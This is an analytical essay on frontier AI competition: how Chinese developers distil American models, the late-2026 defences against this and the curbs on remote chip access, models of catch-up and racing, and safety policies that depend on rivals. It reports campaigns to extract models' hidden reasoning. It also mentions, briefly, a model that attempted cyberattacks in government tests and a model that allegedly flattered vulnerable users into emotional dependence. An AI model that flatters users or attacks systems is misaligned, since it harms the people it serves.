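K3's size limits the danger a little. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more chips, so few criminals could run it at home. They could still rent the chips or use a hosting company that doesn't vet its customers. Before Moonshot published the weights, Zvi put the chance that people would regret the release at about 10%, and the chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake at about 2%.

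## What happened when outputs and chips were closed off in late 2026

If less cautious developers depend on the leaders, cutting off what they take should slow them down. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, and the US government restricted the overseas chips that Chinese developers rent. By late November, Z.ai had reportedly missed the planned date for its next flagship model, and Moonshot's development had reportedly slowed. The evidence, which comes from a few anonymous people, suggests that copying had been helping both companies but gives little idea of how much.

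### The defences at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. More than 4,000 users were involved. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests but didn't say how many worked. Activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, over a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so that burst came too late to help K3. OpenAI closed the route the operators had used and added checks on its models' outputs.

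Two weeks later, Anthropic made a bigger claim, citing "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The company restricts how Claude's reasoning can move between accounts, filters out attempts to extract it, and bans or limits persistent offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

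The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That figure doesn't cover ordinary answers, which a rival can also train on.

Even a 99% cut in exchanges might leave a determined company with enough to be useful. Anthropic counted an average of about 1.6 million exchanges a day between Alibaba and Claude from May to July. One per cent of that is 16,000 a day, or 800,000 in 50 days, which is about as many examples as DeepSeek used to teach Qwen2.5 to reason. The comparison is loose, because exchanges and reasoning tokens are different and many of Alibaba's exchanges weren't training data.

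Anthropic's figures also come from its own evaluations, and it admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The followers did change a leader's conduct here, in ways that lost it business and made its product more awkward to use. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, including the occasional legitimate one, and some developers have had to rewrite software that uses Claude.

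### The rule on overseas data centres

American export controls already limited which chips a company could ship to China, but they did much less to restrict a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Malaysia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced a rule in mid-November to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through "remote computing arrangements". The rule took effect on 19 November.

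The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power that the regulations use. Reuters puts this at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The threshold applies to the combined computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run among connected buildings.

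The threshold restricts pre-training much more than post-training. Running nonstop, 750 H100s supply 18,000 chip-hours a day. They could repeat all of R1's post-training, which took DeepSeek 147,000 hours on similar chips, in about eight days. Pre-training K3 would take them about 17 months, assuming it needed 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, as roughly estimated earlier, and the chips worked as efficiently as Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4.

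The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The White House says Moonshot was using restricted chips in Thailand.

Restricting remote access to AI chips could affect a lot of Chinese computing. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

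The rule may not survive in its present form, though. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a law letting it regulate remote access. The law firm also notes that BIS described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the firm takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

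### The reported effects on Z.ai and Moonshot

The main evidence about the effects is a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its claims come from different anonymous sources, and several are forecasts.

| Claim | Status in late November | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and hadn't done so | Reported fact | Two people |
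| Defences against distillation were part of the reason | Reported fact | One of those two |
| The chip rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later | Forecast | The same person |
| Defences against distillation slowed Moonshot | Reported fact | One person |
| Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead | Reported fact | The same person |
| Moonshot's six months between major releases could become 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing | Forecast | Another person |
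| Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027 | Forecast | The same person |

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would arrive around January 2027 if the company kept to that schedule. Moonshot is exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on, mostly from overseas providers. The source who forecast the longer interval said capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall. Moonshot has been looking for more computing power to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

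The report gives two target dates for GLM-5.5. Two people said Z.ai had planned it for November, but one of them also said the company had hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year. The later date may be a revised target. Either way, Z.ai apparently hadn't finished training the model by late November.

Z.ai did release another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while GLM-5.5 is supposed to have about 3 trillion. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of two to three trillion parameters. If this is even roughly true, missing the GLM-5.5 date set the company back less than it seems, and Z.ai made up some of the loss with its own engineering.

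### Other explanations for the delays

The chip rule can't explain much of what had already gone wrong by 26 November. It had been in force for only a week, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The prospect of a rule could have had some effect earlier. Reuters cites a report that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, but that deal was for future computing power and has no obvious connection with GLM-5.5.

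The defences fit the timing better. OpenAI had stopped the July campaign by the end of that month, and Anthropic had at least some of its new measures working by late September. A company planning to collect training data in October for a November release would have faced these defences.

But large models are often late for ordinary reasons. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, and a developer can easily misjudge how long such a large step up will take. Chinese chips could be another reason. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, and VOA reports that Z.ai has also been working with Huawei. A developer may also delay a finished model. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* relays a report that DeepSeek put off a launch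 in 2025 because it feared it couldn't serve all its users. The two articles may well be giving different explanations for the delay of the same DeepSeek model.

The sources' motives are hard to judge. Someone at a company that is behind schedule might rather blame American obstruction than a training run that went badly. But saying that defences against copying slowed the company down means admitting that it was copying, which Moonshot publicly denies, so the claim is a bit more believable than an ordinary excuse.

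The order of Z.ai's releases does not quite fit the distillation explanation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation should mostly affect post-training for intermediate models, while limits on overseas computing should affect the large pre-training runs behind flagships. But Z.ai released its intermediate model, GLM-5.4, and missed the date for its flagship, GLM-5.5. It may have collected the data for GLM-5.4 before the defences improved. Alternatively, problems with pre-training may have delayed GLM-5.5, in which case the defences contributed less than the source thought.

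DeepSeek may be a better test of the defences. By Anthropic's account it was using Claude heavily in July, so the defences should slow it down if they work. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, and mentioned DeepSeek as one of the developers working with Huawei. A long delay at DeepSeek before February would therefore suggest that the defences worked, although Huawei's chips could again be the cause.

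### What Moonshot's change of teachers shows

Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models is some of the best evidence that the company depended on distillation. If Moonshot had been getting nothing useful from Claude and GPT, it would have had no reason to look for replacements.

The switch also shows that a follower can get around a defence that only some leaders have. Z.ai had already turned to another American developer when Claude Fable's safeguards got in its way. Moonshot's source said that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made their models attractive to distil from. So the better the second-best American models become, the less a follower loses when the best ones are closed to it. Anthropic says that stopping distillation will take cooperation from other model developers and the cloud companies that host their models.

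Moonshot was nevertheless slower, according to the same source. Changing teachers takes work because the developer must check which of the new answers are good and whether they suit its existing data. The new teacher may also be weaker in the skills the developer most wants. It is impossible to tell how much Moonshot lost by switching without scores from a model trained on each teacher's answers.

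### How progress splits into research and diffusion

The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* helps with a related question, which is how much time a leader would have if it stopped. Gan divides the follower's progress into two parts. One is its own research. The other is diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader's work. In the simplest version, the follower's speed is:

speed = a + δG

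Here a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, G is the gap between leader and follower, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because the follower has a lot to learn, and it falls to zero as the follower catches up.

If the leader halts with the gap at G₀, the follower catches up after:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

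This is longer than the follower's previous speed would suggest, because the follower slows down as it gets closer. In the fuller version, the follower's own research also speeds up over time, as it gets more computing power and uses better AI models to help.

The two measures of late 2026 act on different terms in this equation. Defences against distillation reduce δ, although they do not affect papers, published weights or staff moves. The chip rule mostly reduces a. Gan finds that reducing either δ or a lengthens the catch-up time.

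In Gan's baseline, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. With as much computing power as the leader, the same follower would need only 4.4 months. If these estimates are even roughly right, chip controls give a leader far more room to pause than the six-month lag alone would suggest.

### A worked example

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind on a capability index and gains 15 points a year, which resembles the average gap and pace that Epoch AI has reported. If all its progress comes from its own research, it draws level with a halted leader in:

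8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months

Now suppose that half its gain came from the leader's work, and that this help ends on the day of the halt. The follower is left with 7.5 points a year:

8 ÷ 7.5 × 12 = 12.8 months

Gan's formula gives a figure in between, 8.9 months, because in his model the help fades gradually instead of ending at once. The follower's own research adds 0.625 points a month, and diffusion initially adds the same, so δ is 0.625 ÷ 8, or about 0.078. The follower gains 1.25 points a month at first and half that by the end.

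The result depends heavily on the share of progress that comes from the leader:

| Share of the follower's gain that came from the leader | Months to draw level if the help fades | Months if the help ends at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| A quarter | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| Half | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Four fifths | 12.9 | 32.0 |

Nobody has measured the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. Gan infers it from an assumed lead and catch-up time, and his full model implies that it is 81% at the start. But with the catch-up time held at 12 months, the simple formula's result rises from 58% to 94% as the assumed lead shrinks from eight months to four. The estimate is therefore little more than a restatement of his assumptions.

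Apart from some temporary pauses, the leaders kept advancing when they restricted copying in late 2026, so the gap should grow. If the follower in the example lost all its help while the leader kept gaining 15 points a year, the gap would grow from 8 points to almost 12 in six months. Real followers should fall behind more slowly, because they still have other teachers and other channels. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are no further behind the leaders than their predecessors were, either the defences didn't work for long or the copying hadn't mattered much.

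### Whether a cautious leader can afford to slow down

In the example, a leader could stop for three months to fix a safety problem and stay in front, although leaders often argue that they can't slow down because less careful rivals would overtake them. Its 8-point lead would shrink to between about 4 and 6 points. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need between six and 13 months to overtake it. These figures assume that the leader supplies up to half of the follower's gain.

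A leader loses less ground by slowing down than by halting. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion alone can't carry a follower past its source. If half the follower's gain comes from the leader, that threshold is 7.5 points a year, or half the leader's normal pace. If the leader slowed by a quarter, its 8-point lead would shrink towards 4 points and stay there.

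This makes the argument against slowing down look weak when applied to developers like Z.ai and Moonshot, with two complications. First, a smaller lead leaves less room for the next pause. With a 4-point lead, the leader in the example could pause for only about five months before the follower caught up. Second, the follower's computing power keeps growing while the leader waits. Gan calculates this effect for a pause that both sides observe until the follower breaks it. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

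The other complication, which is more serious for any single company, is that all these figures group the leaders together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have often been less than a month of progress apart, so a company that halted alone could lose first place to another leader long before a Chinese developer caught up.

A halt also doesn't recall anything the leader has already released. Followers would still have the research papers, the answers they had already collected, and published weights, including those of the leader's own open models. The leader's existing models would probably remain on sale too, and a follower could go on learning from them until it matched them. The fading column in the table is therefore more realistic than the other one, unless the leader's defences are very good.

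Gan's model measures how far a follower is behind the leader's best model, released or not. For a follower that distils, the gap to the best released model matters more. If a leader stopped training but kept selling its newest model, rivals could still distil that model, whereas if it kept training but held the new model back, they could copy only the older ones.

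## Releases brought forward because of rivals, 2022 to 2025

A rival can lead a developer to release a model earlier, test it less, or lower its price and let more people use it. Shorter testing can miss a dangerous fault, whereas a price cut mainly costs the developer money, but people often group these effects together. Between 2022 and 2025, the pressure to release early and test quickly seems to have come mostly from other leading developers. DeepSeek, the follower that drew the biggest response, mainly pushed OpenAI to offer more at lower prices.

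### ChatGPT and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Google and Anthropic were keeping their own chatbots private. This is the strongest case for the claim that the less cautious developer leads.

Google had been working on chatbots since 2013, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. By 2022 it had LaMDA, a language model that one of its engineers had called sentient. Gizmodo reported that Google took some steps that year to open up LaMDA. But at a staff meeting in December, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI chief Jeff Dean said a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, they worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong.

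Besides its caution about harm, Google had a commercial reason to keep LaMDA private. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click around the web, and so less reason to use Google, as the software executive Aaron Levie argued in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*.

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. When it launched Claude in March 2023, the company says, the gap between Claude and the best public models had already narrowed.

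ChatGPT reportedly set off a "code red" at Google because it threatened the search business. Fortune (2023) reported that Google announced a test launch of Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. The evidence that ChatGPT caused this is unusually good, since Google's leaders had explained in December why they were waiting and stopped waiting two months later. ChatGPT brought the launch forward and gave outsiders access to a chatbot they might not otherwise have seen for a long time. It is much less clear how much testing Bard lost, if any.

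### What OpenAI's lead rested on

OpenAI's lead in chatbots came mainly from its willingness to release one. Google had a working chatbot and had once been well ahead in research. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft invested in OpenAI because it was "very worried" about how far ahead Google was in 2019.

OpenAI's lead in capability came from GPT-4, which it handled more carefully. By SemiAnalysis's dating, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 more than three months before it released ChatGPT, but held the model back until March 2023. GPT-4 then stayed ahead of Google's models for a year. If only reluctance to release had held Google back, it should have caught up soon after it overcame that reluctance. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) said that Google was greatly expanding its efforts to close a technological gap with ChatGPT, so Google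 may have known that it was behind.

ChatGPT therefore shows that a less cautious developer can win users first, which is a narrower claim than the popular one. Those users could still have helped OpenAI lead later by bringing in money for chips. ChatGPT's popularity probably helped OpenAI secure Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. But it can't have helped OpenAI build GPT-4, which already existed when ChatGPT was released.

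### GPT-4o and the week of testing

In 2024 OpenAI, in turn, was worried about Google. It announced GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day* describes the model as twice as fast at half the price. Free users also got features that had required a subscription, such as web search and spoken answers, according to Fortune (2024).

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff felt pressured to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

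A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Afterwards, he said, the team decided not to work that way again.

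OpenAI denied cutting corners. It told Axios that GPT-4o had rated "medium" under the framework and had not reached a high level of risk (*OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit*, 2024). According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to versions of it from early March to late June. Some testing therefore began two months before the release, and some finished about six weeks after it. The late finish may be because OpenAI held back some audio and visual features at first.

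The claim that competition from Google caused the short testing comes mainly from people suing OpenAI, and the Post's report doesn't make that connection. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google and that this made proper safety testing impossible. According to PPC Land, they also allege that months of planned evaluation shrank to seven days. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), another bereaved parent alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team.

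These are allegations, and the Carrier complaint repeats the launch-party quotation from the Post, so it isn't fully independent evidence. "Months into a week" is also hard to reconcile with the outside testing that began in March. Google's event very likely influenced OpenAI's choice of launch date, the day before, but the evidence that it also cut weeks from GPT-4o's testing is weaker.

More time for the preparedness tests might not have prevented the harm the families describe. Those tests assessed catastrophic risks, such as incidents causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lawsuits concern a model that allegedly flattered vulnerable users and made them emotionally dependent on it, and detecting that would have required a different kind of test.

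### OpenAI's response to DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it impressive on X, promised much better models and added "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). Leading developers rarely say so openly that a follower will change their release schedule.

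Releases that OpenAI brought forward are harder to find. The obvious candidate is o3-mini, a small reasoning model released on 31 January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI brought the date forward because of R1. But OpenAI had said in December that it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January, according to Quartz. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said that OpenAI had finalised a version of the model and would release it in "a couple of weeks", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon*. It came out exactly two weeks later. R1 may have brought the release forward by a few days or stopped it from slipping, but it can't have moved the date by much.

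OpenAI may also have brought forward Deep Research, a tool it released on 2 February. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI launched the tool before publishing its safety report. That looks like haste, but the date alone doesn't show that DeepSeek caused it.

R1's effect on access is easier to see. o3-mini was the first reasoning model OpenAI offered to free ChatGPT users, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025). OpenAI also raised the daily limit for some paying users from 50 messages with o1-mini to 150 with o3-mini. For developers, o3-mini cost 63% less per token than o1-mini and 93% less than o1, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI*. But OpenAI had planned o3-mini as a cheaper model before R1 appeared, so R1 can't account for the whole price cut.

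The best evidence that a rival changed what OpenAI released concerns the reasoning text it had hidden since o1. eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* reports that when a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would ever show this text, Altman promised a more detailed version soon and gave "credit to r1 for updating us". Business Today (2025) reported that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, was more guarded because showing the entire thought process could make the models easier to replicate. DeepSeek, which made R1, had therefore persuaded OpenAI to show more of the text that followers like to train on. By 2026 OpenAI was trying to stop people linked to Moonshot from extracting that text.

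Altman also said in that session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing model weights. In the full remark, which Willison (2025) reproduces, he added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new strategy wasn't the company's highest priority. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models six months later, in August 2025. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only one cause of the change, along with customer demand for more flexible models and the narrowing gap between OpenAI and its competitors. Even the larger gpt-oss model was well behind GPT-5, so the release widened access to capabilities OpenAI had already surpassed but didn't advance the frontier.

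### Shorter testing and the second "code red"

According to Georgetown Law, the Financial Times reported on 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. OpenAI released o3 six days later. If the report is right, this change is more worrying than any price cut.

DeepSeek can't be the original cause of a general cut in testing, because OpenAI had already limited GPT-4o's tests to a week eight months before R1 came out. The report came less than three months after R1, so competition from DeepSeek may have contributed, but OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and xAI.

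Google put OpenAI under pressure again with Gemini 3 Pro, which took the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 18 November 2025. Altman declared a "code red" of his own, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro took the record. That was far too little time for a new training run, so OpenAI must already have been working on GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 could have brought GPT-5.2's release forward by a few weeks at most.

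The contest was also partly about popularity. ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* summarises a Wall Street Journal article reporting that Altman's memo referred to "user signals", which are collected by showing people two answers and recording which they prefer. OpenAI had used these signals heavily in training GPT-4o, and people loved the result, but the prerelease versions trained this way improved little on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. Pressure from Google could therefore push OpenAI towards a more likeable model, the kind that the families suing OpenAI complain about, without advancing the frontier.

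### Which rivals caused which changes

Sorted by effect, the episodes look like this. A dash means that the evidence doesn't establish a change.

| Episode | Rival | Release date | Testing | Price or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, February 2023 | OpenAI, a leader | Earlier | – | Outsiders could try a Google chatbot |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google, a leader | Earlier, plaintiffs allege | Main risk tests done in one week | Half the price and more free features |
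| o3-mini and visible reasoning, early 2025 | DeepSeek, a follower | Earlier by days, if at all | – | Free reasoning model, higher limits, more reasoning shown |
| Testing cuts reported in April 2025 | No single rival | – | Less time and fewer resources | – |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | DeepSeek, among other causes | – | – | Free weights |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Google, a leader | Earlier by weeks at most | – | – |

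A leading developer has commercial reasons to respond differently to followers and to other leaders. A follower with a cheap copy may take customers who don't need the best model, but the leader can keep them by cutting prices or giving more away. If another leader has a better model, a discount helps less and the developer needs a new release.

Wider access lets more people misuse a model, but there is little evidence here that fast followers made leading developers test less.

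Six episodes are too few to establish a firm rule, and five of them concern OpenAI's releases or testing. Many former OpenAI employees have spoken publicly and the company has faced several lawsuits, so outsiders know more about its rushed decisions than about those of Google or Anthropic. DeepSeek is also the only follower in the table. A case at another company that outsiders don't know about could change these conclusions.

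### Whether imitation slows the race

Followers arguably also slow the leaders down. If a rival can copy a breakthrough within four months, a developer earns less from being first, so it has less reason to hurry or take risks.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, provides a way to work through this argument. In the model, several laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make it safe, and a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all of them stood to gain. Laboratory n's expected payoff is:

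Uₙ = e^(−H) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Πpₙ + B)

H is the total danger from all the laboratories, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Tₙ is the number of months the laboratory takes to reach the most advanced AI, and r is a monthly discount for waiting. Every laboratory has a business worth B if there is no catastrophe. One also wins a commercial prize worth Π, and laboratory n's chance of winning it is:

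pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σₘ e^(−κTₘ)

Here κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early matters, and Gan sets it to 0.075. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three were level. A one-month lead raises the chance only to 35%.

Slowing down costs a laboratory some of that chance. In equilibrium, it accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces total danger by at least:

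Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, and π is the prize as a share of everything they stand to gain. With three laboratories, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the same pace for all three, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because nobody could win the prize by going faster.

In Gan's model, racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ to produce the 50% research share. The model therefore shows how the incentives work, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

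Imitation could lower κ, the advantage of being first, since arriving first matters less if a copy soon follows. When Gan halves κ, the laboratories cut their research share to 8% and take 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. So in this model, copying slows the race even when it removes only part of that advantage.

But a follower that catches up also adds a competitor. Going from three laboratories to four raises the hurdle from 8.3% to 10.6%. The laboratories then spend 95% on capability research, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. This result depends on Gan's assumption that each laboratory carries a smaller share of the danger as more join. If each adds a fixed amount of danger instead, a fourth needn't make the others go faster, although the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

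R1 is a weak test of which effect is stronger. Altman admitted that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*, but he also promised faster releases, the opposite of what the contrary argument predicts. That promise doesn't show that OpenAI actually released models faster, and nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without imitators.

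### The open-source proposition

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published everything it learned about capabilities at once. They would all then work from one shared frontier, and the speed of progress would depend on the average of their research efforts:

z = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

If one laboratory did more research, it would bring the arrival date forward for everyone. It couldn't get ahead of the others, so its chance of the prize would stay at 1/N. The second term of the hurdle, which represents the contest, would therefore disappear.

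Publishing would also make each laboratory give the danger its full weight against the benefit. In an ordinary race among three laboratories, each gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. With a shared frontier, a laboratory's extra research also has only a third of the usual effect on its own arrival date. The benefit and the danger shrink by the same proportion, so the laboratory weighs them as it would under the common rule. The hurdle falls to r, or 0.25%, and the laboratories slow to the coordinated pace.

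At that pace, Gan calculates, they use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt. No company would run its business this way, but the direction of the result matters more than the number.

The proposition holds only if laboratories publish everything immediately. A laboratory that publishes late gains a head start, which partly restores the contest. If it keeps some research private, it has a reason to speed up that research. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who also get the published findings. It also assumes that all the laboratories reach the goal together, but one with more chips could use the same findings sooner.

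R1 met few of these conditions. DeepSeek published R1's weights and methods, but not its training data, about four months after OpenAI had shown the capability. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose findings would matter most, kept most of theirs private. An open release by a follower mainly helps other followers catch up, so in Gan's model it is more likely to add contestants than to end the contest.

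## Withheld models, pauses and rules that depend on rivals, 2025 to 2026

Companies rarely admit that a rival made them less careful, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed for that possibility in their written safety policies. Both also held back models and paused some of their training in 2026. Less careful developers did not take the lead during that time, but the pauses were too short to show what effect a long pause would have.

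### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create an entirely new kind of threat, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

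In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It can then lower its safeguards only if it announces the change, the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

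A rival that trails OpenAI could trigger the clause, because High is a fixed standard that OpenAI may have passed long before. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is close to the kind of release the clause describes, because anyone can download it and it attempted cyberattacks in government tests. But it may not have been capable enough to count. One way to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and K3 usually failed even on an undefended network.

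The conditions are easier to meet when the rival is more careless, since even weak safeguards are more protective than none. And if a dangerous model is already free to download, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little to the overall risk.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its safety advisers judge whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't promise to announce when this changes a decision, so outsiders might never find out.

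Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, but it announced only stricter safeguards in its main statement on the subject in August 2026. By then OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may not survive.

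### Anthropic's rule about a significant lead

Anthropic changed its rules more radically. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to making its own models acceptably safe whatever anyone else did, even if that meant pausing. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to carry out the industry-wide measures by itself.

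Anthropic gave up its strongest promise because of a forecast about careless rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which is almost exactly the claim that the least careful developer wins. The company acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

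An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model. Anthropic roughly defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a "significant lead" |
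| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

One careless competitor close behind could release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay, because the company would no longer be clearly alone and could no longer say that all its competitors were careful. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader becomes less safe as the gap behind it closes. It is hard to say how close the competitor would have to be, because Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant" in months.

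Anthropic had another reason for the change besides its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points this out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and blames Anthropic for letting people think otherwise.

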